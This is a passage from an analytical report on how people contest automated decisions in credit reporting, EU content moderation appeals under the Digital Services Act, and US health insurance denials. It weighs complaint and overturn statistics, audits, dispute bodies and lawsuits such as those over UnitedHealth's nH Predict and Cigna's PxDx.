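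The 40% is a poor estimate of the overturn rate. One person can complain about up to four companies in a single submission. The companies chose the outcome category themselves, and the CFPB said in June 2026 that they had interpreted "non-monetary relief" differently. It also said that credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools had driven up the number of complaints, including some about accurate entries. It concluded that it could not rely on the data to reflect what consumers experience.

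Even the number of people who had already disputed an entry is uncertain. About nine in ten people who complained about the three largest bureaus said they had first tried to resolve the problem with the company. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), Equifax confirmed these earlier attempts in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian confirmed them about as often as consumers reported them. People who complain about Equifax are unlikely to behave so differently from people who complain about Experian, so the gap probably comes mainly from how the companies keep or read their records.

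This could matter more under the CFPB's new rules. On February 4, 2026, it added notices telling consumers to dispute an entry with the credit bureau before complaining to the CFPB. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* explains that they must also wait 45 days, the longest an investigation may take. The CFPB is considering letting credit bureaus return complaints from people who skipped this step. If a bureau can rely on its own records to decide who skipped it, it might turn away people whose disputes it never recorded. The CFPB says it is working with the bureaus on ways to identify earlier disputes.

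The CFPB (2022) had called the complaint process a key backstop for people whose disputes fail. Consumer advocates object to the change, and NCLC (2026), a consumer law organisation, called the statements that people must now accept "onerous and legally dubious". The CFPB's reason has some merit, because mass-produced complaints can delay genuine ones. But crude filters can also stop genuine complaints. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) mentions bureau software that rejects batches of complaints with the same phrases. Someone who cannot write a formal letter is especially likely to copy a template or ask a chatbot, so the filter may reject their complaint but accept one from someone who can afford a lawyer.

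### Individual challenges or audits

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that individual rights should not be the main tool for controlling algorithms. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use these rights, and a person who succeeds may fix her own case while the fault continues to affect everyone else. They put more hope in measures that apply to the whole system, such as impact assessments and certification.

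Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban replied to this kind of view in 2021, when most American proposals relied on audits and impact assessments and gave individuals little say. They defended a right to contest as a way to treat people as more than entries in a dataset, and because people know facts about their own lives that can reveal mistakes.

The history of TransUnion's terrorism alerts supports Edwards and Veale. The bureau sold lenders an alert that compared only customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others. Sandra Cortez was falsely matched when she was buying a car. She sued and won, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2010. But TransUnion was still comparing only names in 2011, and thousands of other files contained alerts produced in the same way.

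Audits, by contrast, can miss errors that only the affected person can identify. Suppose the 400 wrong loans are spread over two million files. An auditor who checks 1,000 files at random has an 18% chance of drawing at least one of them. Even then, the file will look normal, because only the borrower and her bank statements can show that she repaid the loan. An impact assessment before launch would also have missed the fault, which appeared later.

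A biased scoring model is much easier to find by auditing many decisions than by examining one. If a model approves 60% of applicants in one district and 55% of equally qualified applicants in another, no rejected applicant can see this in her own file, but an auditor who compares 2,000 such applicants from each district will detect it about nine times in ten.

The choice therefore depends largely on the kind of error. People are good at spotting wrong data and missing facts, while audits are better at finding biased predictions and unjust rules. The FTC's study combined the two by drawing a random sample, as an auditor would, and relying on participants to recognise the mistakes in their own files. This also reduced the burden that worries Edwards and Veale, because the researchers approached and helped people who might never have complained.

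The argument from dignity is harder to test. An audit may fix the model that refused someone but leave her without an answer, and a bank that owes her an explanation still owes it after publishing an error rate. But a right does little for her dignity if she has no realistic way to use it.

### Making one challenge count for others

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes, along with periodic reviews of recurring issues and a way for people to petition for new rules. It also warns that appeal procedures can become a performance that changes little. The paper focuses mainly on whether the public accepts an algorithm's authority as rightful, and does not test whether registers reduce errors.

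Inconsistent categories make outcomes in the CFPB's public complaint database hard to compare. A better register would use consistent categories and record how many decisions the organisation made, why each successful challenge succeeded, and whether anyone looked for similar cases. Researchers could then calculate appeal rates and notice a cluster of errors from one supplier. Publishers would need to be careful with small categories, because a single appeal in a small town could identify the person who filed it.

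A register still depends on somebody reading it. A more direct method is a trigger, a rule that makes the organisation search for similar cases after a certain number of successful challenges with the same cause. Low appeal rates are the main difficulty. The table shows how likely a search is if each of the 400 borrowers in the example has the same small chance of winning a dispute:

| Chance that a borrower disputes the entry and wins | Search after one success | Search after three successes |
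|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 76% |
| 0.25% | 63% | 8% |

With a low threshold, the bureau would find more faults but also start more searches that find none. It could limit the extra work by first running a simple query, such as listing every loan from the same bank that should have closed in the same month, and investigating further only if the results looked odd.

The bureaus already have some of the data for this. Their dispute system added a report on "like cases" in July 2025, according to its release notes (e-OSCAR, 2025). The report groups repeated disputes about one consumer's account over 120 days, which may help a supplier recognise that the same person keeps complaining. But finding a shared fault would require grouping disputes from different people by supplier, type of entry and date.

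After the wrong records are found, the decisions based on them still have to be corrected. Suppose 150 of the 400 borrowers have since applied for loans, and 60 of them were refused but would have passed if their debt had been recorded correctly. The bank does not know who they are, but the bureau knows which lenders received their reports. It could send corrections to those lenders, which would rerun the old applications and write to the 60 people. None of them would have to file a challenge or even know about the mistake beforehand. Governments have similarly refunded whole groups of people who were charged unlawful benefit debts, though often only after years of pressure.

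Lenders can find and correct other refusals caused by the same error only if they have kept the applications and the version of the model that scored them. They have little reason to search voluntarily, because each corrected refusal could lead to a claim for compensation. Lawmakers could exempt companies that search promptly from penalties while still requiring them to compensate people for their actual losses.

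Collective lawsuits put pressure on companies that do not search for other people affected by the same error. They also spread the cost of lawyers and experts over many people, so people have used them to enforce credit-report law in hiring as well as lending. In 2011, the year after Cortez won on appeal, a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of a false terrorism alert. Ramirez sued TransUnion and represented 8,185 people whose files contained the alert.

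The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that only the 1,853 of them whose reports TransUnion had sent to other companies during the period at issue could seek damages for the false alerts. It found that the other 6,332 had not suffered a concrete enough harm. Such lawsuits are therefore less useful against errors that have not yet led a lender to refuse anyone a loan, even though those errors are the easiest to correct.

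## Appeals against content moderation

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts an online platform removes, restricts or leaves up. On the largest platforms, software makes most of these decisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, lets people in the EU challenge moderation decisions whether or not software played a part.

### One removed photo

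Facebook removed an artistic nude by a photographer in the Czech Republic, although blurring hid both nipples, in line with the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta. In December 2025 the photographer took the dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, a private body in Dublin. The centre disagreed with the removal and recommended restoring the photo for adults only, which Meta did in March 2026, according to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026).

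Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post must send the person who posted it a statement of reasons. The statement must give the restriction imposed, the facts and the rule it was based on, any use of automated means, and the ways to challenge the decision.

Article 20 gives the author at least six months to complain to the platform for free. If the complaint shows that the post broke neither the law nor the platform's rules, the platform must reverse its decision and explain the result. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means", according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

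Article 21 adds outside review by a dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The user can choose any certified body that covers the platform and the language, and does not have to complain to the platform first. The user can also go to court at any point.

| Route | Who pays | Does the result bind the platform? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the platform | The platform | It must carry out its own decision | Median of 0.9 hours on Facebook and Instagram, January to June 2025 |
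| Certified dispute body | The platform; the user pays nothing or a small fee | No, but the platform must engage in good faith | Average of 65 days at Appeals Centre Europe; the normal limit is 90 |
| Court | The user at first, and usually the loser in the end | Yes | Often months or years |

Appeals Centre Europe checks whether the platform followed its own policies, including any human rights exceptions they contain. That suited the photographer, whose picture seems to have complied with the policy. Someone who thinks the policy itself is unjust would probably have to go to court. European users have a better chance in court than Americans, whose lawsuits against platforms often fail because of Section 230.

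### What platforms tell people

Platforms also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, in late 2023. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X. These inconsistencies are a reason to distrust the statistics, but they are weaker evidence of whether recipients could understand their statements.

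Courts can check in individual cases whether a platform properly explained its decision. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against X, which had restricted a user's account without properly telling him why. He had to sue to get a better answer, which few people would do over a restricted account.

The best evidence on how people react to removals is from Reddit, where volunteers do much of the moderating. In a study published in 2019, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 users a few hours after each had a post removed. About 37% did not understand why, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair. The survey predates the EU's Digital Services Act, and people who answer such surveys may be angrier than those who don't.

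Explaining the rule would not satisfy everyone. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues studied how people wrote appeals and found that many objected to more than the decision. Some disputed the purpose of moderating content at all, while others complained about the use of automation or the inconsistency of the whole system.

### How often platforms change their minds

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions were based on the platforms' own terms.

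Newer figures come from the first reports on a common EU template, which cover July to December 2025. In Kieran Maynard's private compilation, *DSA appeals do they work*, the large platforms that disclosed outcomes had wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, or 39%. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not report their outcomes. If it decided all of them, the combined reversal rate could be between 28% and 56%. The apparent rise from 30% to 39% may therefore reflect differences in which platforms reported which data.

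Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers an earlier period, January to June 2025, but is detailed enough to show how much the rates depend on the rule. Software made 81% of the content removals and 97% of the account closures.

| What Facebook removed in the EU | Removals | Complaints | Appeal rate | Restored, as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary content | 23.8 million | 2.25 million | 9% | 35% |
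| Spam | 10.9 million | 389,000 | 4% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 396,000 | 14% | 55% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 312,000 | 23% | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 197,000 | 21% | 12% |
| Accounts | 108.7 million | 3.8 million | 3% | 23% |

The rates are approximate, because some complaints concern removals from an earlier period and some restorations follow earlier complaints. The appeal rate for accounts is low probably because most of the closed accounts were fake and nobody wanted them back. Facebook had about 264 million monthly users in the EU, so it can hardly have closed 108.7 million accounts of real people in six months. Facebook restored 861,537 accounts after a complaint, which is a better indication of how many people it wrongly shut out, though this number excludes people who did not complain.

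A person who reports someone else's post can also complain if Facebook leaves it up. Of 1.9 million such complaints about ordinary content, only about 10% led to a removal.

### Facebook and TikTok

TikTok reported removing 27.8 million pieces of content in the EU in the first half of 2025 (TikTok, 2025). It reported 112 million in the second half, when it counted comments for the first time (Mobile Marketing Reads, *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*). If TikTok had received one million complaints in each period, its appeal rate would have fallen from 3.6% to 0.9%, even though the number of complaints stayed the same.

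The platforms' measures of quality are also hard to compare. TikTok claims that its automated moderation is 97.6% accurate. Meta reports an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed, of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. It calls this only an approximate indicator of accuracy. For ordinary Facebook content the rate is higher in every official EU language, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, so the 4.1% must include other decisions, probably account closures.

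Comparing the platforms on cases decided by the same outside reviewers would be fairer. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 55% of the 341 Facebook removals and 49% of the 83 TikTok removals for which it could look at the post. Chance could easily explain the gap, given so few TikTok cases. The comparison also covers only removals that users disputed.

### Winning because the platform sent nothing

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and found about 12,400 eligible. It decided 10,285, 88% of them in the user's favour. But it had seen the disputed content in fewer than 3,000 of these cases. In the other 7,378, it decided for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content within 30 days.

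| Dispute | Decided after review | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 (calculated from the other figures) |
| Platform left reported content up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| All decisions | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

The centre's headline figure of 59% mostly describes content that platforms left up. Campaign groups submitted many of these cases in bulk, often about hate speech. The 52% figure is more relevant to someone who has lost a post, and the 35% figure to someone who has lost an account, though the 35% is based on a small and possibly unusual set of cases.

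A default decision shows only that the platform did not cooperate, which early press coverage made unclear. In the centre's first report, more than three-quarters of decisions went against the platforms, but RTÉ explained that about two-thirds of those were defaults.

Meta failed to supply evidence in account cases more often than any other company. The centre received the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post, or sent the user's profile description instead. Every week, the centre hears from users who have formally won their disputes and are understandably frustrated.

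Some gaps in platforms' cooperation have causes other than a refusal to take part. YouTube said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun sending content. Thomas Hughes, who runs the centre, discussed the figures with Courthouse News but stopped short of calling the platforms systematically noncompliant.

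Other dispute bodies have had similar trouble. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares five of them. At User Rights in Berlin, 66% of decisions on restricted content were based on the platform's failure to supply that content, and nearly all of these favoured the user. Austria's body reported that a complicated process for connecting with platforms had hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases.

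The funding of these bodies also deserves some suspicion. Platforms pay the fees but users choose the body, so a body that often sides with users may attract more cases and earn more. A body could also favour a platform it depends on for funding. Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, an appeals panel that Meta created and funded, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. But the centre has ruled against Meta many times, so it seems unlikely to be unduly loyal to the company. Neither concern can explain the default decisions, which depend on what the platform sends.

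### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

User Rights asks platforms what they did after each case. Across all platforms, they ended up treating the content as User Rights had recommended in 64.9% of cases, but the rate was nearly 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so they overstate how often platforms changed a decision when User Rights recommended a change.

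A stricter measure is how often the person who complained got what they wanted. Eder and colleagues put this at 69% for TikTok, 53% for LinkedIn and below 7% for Meta. In 35.8% of all completed cases, the person won without a ruling because the platform gave in as soon as it saw the complaint. This share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Several of the researchers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so both employers would benefit if platforms took dispute settlement more seriously.

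Meta's own figure is higher. It received 491 rulings about Facebook in the first half of 2025, of which 295 went against it, and it says it implemented 32%. Meta does not explain the percentage. It cannot have counted all 196 rulings in its favour as implemented, since they alone make up 40% of the total. It therefore probably carried out between 94 and 157 of the rulings against it, depending on whether the 32% refers to those 295 or to all 491. Meta also reports a median time of 42.5 hours for these disputes, but it measures from when the ruling arrives, after the user has already waited for weeks.

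Appeals Centre Europe has no consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions. It does have information on over 1,000 decisions about content left up on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, all in disputes brought by three campaign groups. In most of these cases, it found that the post broke the platform's own rules. The platforms told it that they had carried out only a handful of the decisions, and they rejected the rest or did not reply.

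Dispute bodies therefore give users a useful second opinion, but are a poor way to force a platform to act. A ruling that explains its reasons could still help a user decide whether to sue.

### Can people review millions of complaints?

Facebook received more than two million complaints about removed content in the same six months as those 491 outside rulings, so for nearly everyone the platform's own review is the only one. Critics often object that nobody can properly review so many complaints so quickly, and that the human review Article 20 seems to promise cannot be real.

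The number of complaints is less of an obstacle to human review than it seems. Facebook received about 6.1 million complaints about removed content and closed accounts. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 505,000 hours, or about 560 full-time reviewers working for six months. Including complaints from people who had reported others would raise this to about 820 reviewers. Facebook would have needed more than 12,000 to make all the original decisions by hand at the same pace. Meta listed about 7,900 reviewers for the EU's official languages, shared with Instagram and, in some languages, with the rest of the world. These reviewers have other work, but reviewing complaints would occupy only some of them.

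Half of all complaints got a decision within 0.9 hours. That speed is what one would expect if software decided most of them, but it does not prove that software did, because 0.9 hours is also long enough for a person to look at a photo if staff work around the clock. Meta's report does not give the number of complaints that a person read, or the time spent reading them.

Appeals are harder to handle in small languages. Meta had one reviewer for Maltese, three each for Estonian and Latvian, and none for Irish. If the Maltese reviewer removed a post as hate speech, no other Maltese reviewer could hear the appeal. Content such as nudity seldom needs a language expert, and Meta had about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for it.

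The reviewer may also have nothing new to consider. In October 2025, the European Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta (EUbusiness, *Brussels says TikTok and Meta in breach of EU's internet transparency rules*, 2025). Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's finding that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their appeals or add evidence. Meta denies breaking the law and says it has changed its appeal tools. If the Commission is right, a person who quoted a slur to condemn it could not explain that to the reviewer. The photographer had less need to explain, because the blurring was visible in the picture. This may be one reason why Facebook restores far more nudity than hateful conduct after complaints, although people may also bring weaker appeals over hateful conduct.

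In the audits compared in KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*, independent auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties. KPMG identifies complaint handling under Article 20 as one of the worst areas.

Even a quick review can help people who never complained, if the platform uses it to find faulty rules. X's *DSA Transparency Report* says that its engineers re-examine an automated rule when its complaint or overturn rate changes sharply. Meta describes a similar check. These checks resemble the search for similar cases that credit bureaus lack, but neither company says how often it restores the other posts that a faulty rule removed.

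Meta is cutting its EU moderators, whose number fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report, according to Social Media Today, and the company plans to replace some human moderation with AI. By the estimate above, 5,900 people could still give every Facebook complaint five minutes. It is less certain whether Article 20 requires that. "Not solely" automated could mean that a person must look at each complaint, but a platform might argue that staff need only supervise the software and check a sample of its answers.

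## Appeals against health insurance denials

American health insurers require doctors to get approval before some treatments, a step called prior authorisation. For other treatments, insurers decide whether to pay afterwards, when the doctor or hospital submits a claim. A patient who is wrongly refused approval may go without care. If the insurer wrongly denies a claim, the patient or her doctor may be left with the bill.

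Much of the evidence comes from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. More than half of its members choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the benefits in return for a fixed payment per person. Fixed payments may give insurers an incentive to refuse care, a central concern in HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's inspector general.

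### How software enters the decision

The simplest programs approve a request if it meets a list of conditions and otherwise pass it to a nurse or doctor. Other programs flag claims for denial, for example because the diagnosis is not on the insurer's list for that procedure. Cigna's PxDx works roughly like this.

A third use is to predict how much care someone will need. The insurance critic Wendell Potter writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, that UnitedHealth's nH Predict compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care she should need. If the insurer relies on the estimate, it may stop paying on the predicted day.

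A patient needs different evidence to contest an incorrectly programmed rule than to contest a predicted length of stay. If the insurer has programmed a rule incorrectly, as the HHS Office of Inspector General found in some payment denials, the claim and the rule are enough to prove the mistake. A predicted stay can be a good estimate for similar patients and still be wrong for her, so she needs evidence about her own recovery, such as a therapist's notes that she cannot yet climb stairs.

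When an insurer denies a treatment on grounds of medical necessity, because it does not think the patient needs it, a clinician usually has to approve the denial. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer's medical director is responsible for the clinical accuracy of all such decisions. But insurers deny many claims on other grounds. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers private plans sold on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Of the reasons the insurers offering these plans gave for denying in-network claims, only 5% concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative, such as missing information or a late claim, and 36% were "other".

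### From the insurer to an outside reviewer

Patients first appeal to the insurer that turned them down. What happens if the insurer upholds its decision depends on the type of plan.

| | Medicare Advantage | Marketplace and most employer plans |
|---|---|---|
| First appeal | The insurer; for medical necessity, a doctor who did not make the first decision | The insurer; someone who did not make the first decision |
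| Usual time limit for treatment not yet given | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Outside review | Automatic if the insurer upholds the denial | Only if the patient asks, and mainly for medical disputes |
| After that | Administrative law judge, Medicare Appeals Council, federal court | The outside decision binds the insurer; a lawsuit may still be possible |

Medicare Advantage patients can use a faster appeal when their insurer stops paying for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The insurer must give at least two days' notice, and the patient normally has until noon on the day before coverage ends to ask for an independent review. If she wins, the insurer can send a new notice once it believes she has recovered enough, so she may have to appeal more than once during the same stay.

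Few marketplace patients appeal to an outside reviewer. KFF counted at least 5,881 external appeals in 2024, about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld. In a 2023 survey, only 34% of marketplace members knew they had a right to external review. In a study of four states, outside reviewers overturned almost half of all the denials they decided and 30% of those for cancer genetic tests, which suggests that some patients who did not seek external review would have won.

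Automatic outside review may also change how insurers handle the first appeal. In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials, while marketplace insurers overturned 43%, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). HHS OIG has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers review appeals more closely because they know an outside reviewer will see any denial they uphold. This is plausible, but the two groups of enrollees also differ in age, illness and the treatments they request.

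### What the appeal figures cover

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has the most complete figures for Medicare. The table shows them alongside KFF's marketplace figures, which cover claims for treatment already given.

| | Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | Traditional Medicare requests, fiscal 2024 | Marketplace in-network claims, 2024 |
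|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 52.8 million | 628,243 | 451 million |
| Denied, wholly or partly | 4.1 million (7.7%) | 143,705 (22.9%) | About 85 million (19%) |
| Appeal rate | 11.5% | 6.4% (2022) | 0.3% |
| Overturn rate | 80.7% | 28.7% (2022) | 34–37% |

The last figure is a range because KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of appealed marketplace denials, but its counts (165,863 of 262,982) give 63%. The government withholds very small numbers, which may explain the difference.

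These figures cover all denials, whether or not an algorithm was involved. Insurers do not have to report which denials involved software, so nobody can use the figures to compare algorithmic denials with others. In Medicare Advantage, appeals reversed about 9% of all denials, and about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. For the reasons given earlier, neither the 9% nor the 80.7% is an error rate.

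Denial rates are a poor way to compare insurers. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests for approval in 2024 and Elevance denied 4.2%, but UnitedHealth received one request per member and Elevance received three. Both therefore denied about 13 requests per 100 members. Elevance may require approval for more treatments that it nearly always approves.

A federal rule required insurers to publish their 2025 denial rates by the end of March 2026 and, as Advisory Board (2026) notes, to justify any denials. KFF found that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 7.7%, because KFF weighted the newer rates by membership, whereas the older figure counts every request equally. For example, if UnitedHealth and Elevance had the same number of members, weighting their 2024 rates by membership would give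 8.5%, while pooling their requests would give 6.4%. KFF considers the newer rates similar to the older ones.

### A random sample of denials

HHS OIG looked for errors in a better way, by sampling denials at random whether or not anyone had appealed them. The sample had 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts compared each eligible case with Medicare's rules. If the answer depended on medical need, a doctor read the patient's records, and a panel of three had to agree before the care counted as medically necessary.

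HHS OIG estimated that 13% of the denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. For these insurers, that came to 1,631 denials in one week, or about 85,000 a year. HHS OIG also sampled refusals to pay for treatment already given, and found that 18% were for claims that met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own billing rules.

One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such limit, and doctors who reviewed the file concluded that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. In other cases, insurers asked for documents they already had and then denied the request when the doctor did not send them again.

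This sample of denials shows more about error than an overturn rate does because it includes people who never appealed. It also suggests how many errors appeals miss. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 1.5 million requests and overturned 86,193 of those denials on appeal, or nearly 6%. Even if every reversal had corrected an error of the kind found in the sample, more than half of such errors would have remained. The comparison is rough because the years and insurers differ slightly.

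Given the sample size, the 13% figure has a margin of error of at least four percentage points either way, and doctors can disagree about what a patient needs. HHS OIG could not determine whether all these denials broke the rules, because Medicare's guidance at the time did not make clear when an insurer could add its own medical criteria. It also did not estimate how many of the denials involved an algorithm.

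America's Health Insurance Plans, the insurers' association, called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95% of requests, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). Both percentages can be right. If insurers deny 5% of requests and 13% of those denials are wrong, about one request in 150 ends in a wrong denial, a small share that still matters to a patient who needs a walker.

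### Denials of nursing care

Almost all Medicare Advantage members need approval for a stay in a skilled nursing facility. Refusals are expensive, since Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for such a stay in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. In June 2026, the HHS inspector general published new figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). They cover requests for admission in June 2024 at 19 insurers, which had about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

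The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Half of all requests went through naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict. NaviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials that were appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

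This high rate means UnitedHealth conceded to almost everyone who appealed. Its first decisions may have been very poor, or it may have preferred not to defend them before an outside reviewer. Either way, these patients had good reason to appeal, yet more than four in five denials across the 19 insurers went unchallenged.

Appeals over more intensive care succeeded less often. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* gives overturn rates of 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation facilities. NaviHealth denied 73% and 68% of requests for these two types of facility, so its low denial rate for nursing facilities does not show that it was generally lenient.

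In *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, LeadingAge, an association of care providers that had asked for the investigation, interprets the reversals as a sign that first decisions were often wrong. Its members have a financial interest in more approvals, though the inspector general reached much the same conclusion about nursing facilities. The figures are less informative about nH Predict because they concern who gets into a facility, while the main dispute over the program is about when the insurer stops paying for people already there.

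### The lawsuits over nH Predict and PxDx

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and another family sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They want to represent other members whose coverage ended in the same way.

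Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that it used the nH Predict algorithm to override doctors and knew that patients won about 90% of appeals. This alleged overturn rate is the source of the widely repeated "90% error rate". They also claim that only 0.2% of patients appealed, far below the 18% that HHS OIG found for nursing facility admissions.

HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a patient predicted to need 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the report is right, staff had very little room to disagree with the prediction. UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is only a guide and that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

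No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). The plaintiffs say their plan documents promised that clinicians would make coverage decisions. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that this argument made the insurer's actual use of the tool relevant. The plaintiffs may therefore win if they can show that nH Predict made decisions the contract reserved for clinicians, even without proving that its predictions are poor.

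The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, issued on March 9, 2026, gave the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence. It wholly or partly granted six of their seven categories of requests, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's Payer Issues. UnitedHealth must disclose information about how it built the program, whether it meant the program to replace doctors, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth.

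The case then turned to whether the families may represent a larger group. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until September 14 to submit expert evidence on this question. UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) argues against this, objecting that the deadline for new defences passed more than a year earlier. As of late September, the case had not reached trial. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faced a similar lawsuit.

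In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used its PxDx system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review takes place after treatment. Patients may still have to pay the bill, however. Patients have sued Cigna, and HEALTH CARE un-covered described the case as still pending in September 2026.

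### Rules that reserve denials for clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision, and any AI tool must consider the patient's own medical history instead of relying only on group data. The law generally does not apply to Medicare Advantage or to employer plans in which the employer pays the claims itself.

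Federal rules for Medicare Advantage are similar in substance. Since the 2024 plan year, insurers may not apply stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare, though they may add their own where Medicare's are incomplete. In February 2024, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use software to help predict a patient's length of stay but may not stop paying for care based on the prediction alone.

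The rules on predictions address what Lokken's family alleges. But requiring a clinician to decide would do little about PxDx, because doctors already signed those denials. A minimum review time would be a crude remedy, but regulators could at least ask insurers to record what the doctor opened and for how long.

Evidence that these rules reduce wrong denials is weak. KFF reports that the Medicare Advantage denial rate rose from 6.4% in 2023 to 7.7% in 2024, the first year of the stricter criteria. Some insurers had stopped requiring approval for certain treatments or from trusted doctors, which can raise the rate by removing easily approved requests from the total. That does not fully explain the rise, because denials per 100 members also rose, from about 11.5 to 13. The rise does not prove that the rule failed, since denials might have risen more without it. A second random sample like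 the one from 2019 would be much better evidence, particularly on whether insurers still impose criteria that Medicare does not.

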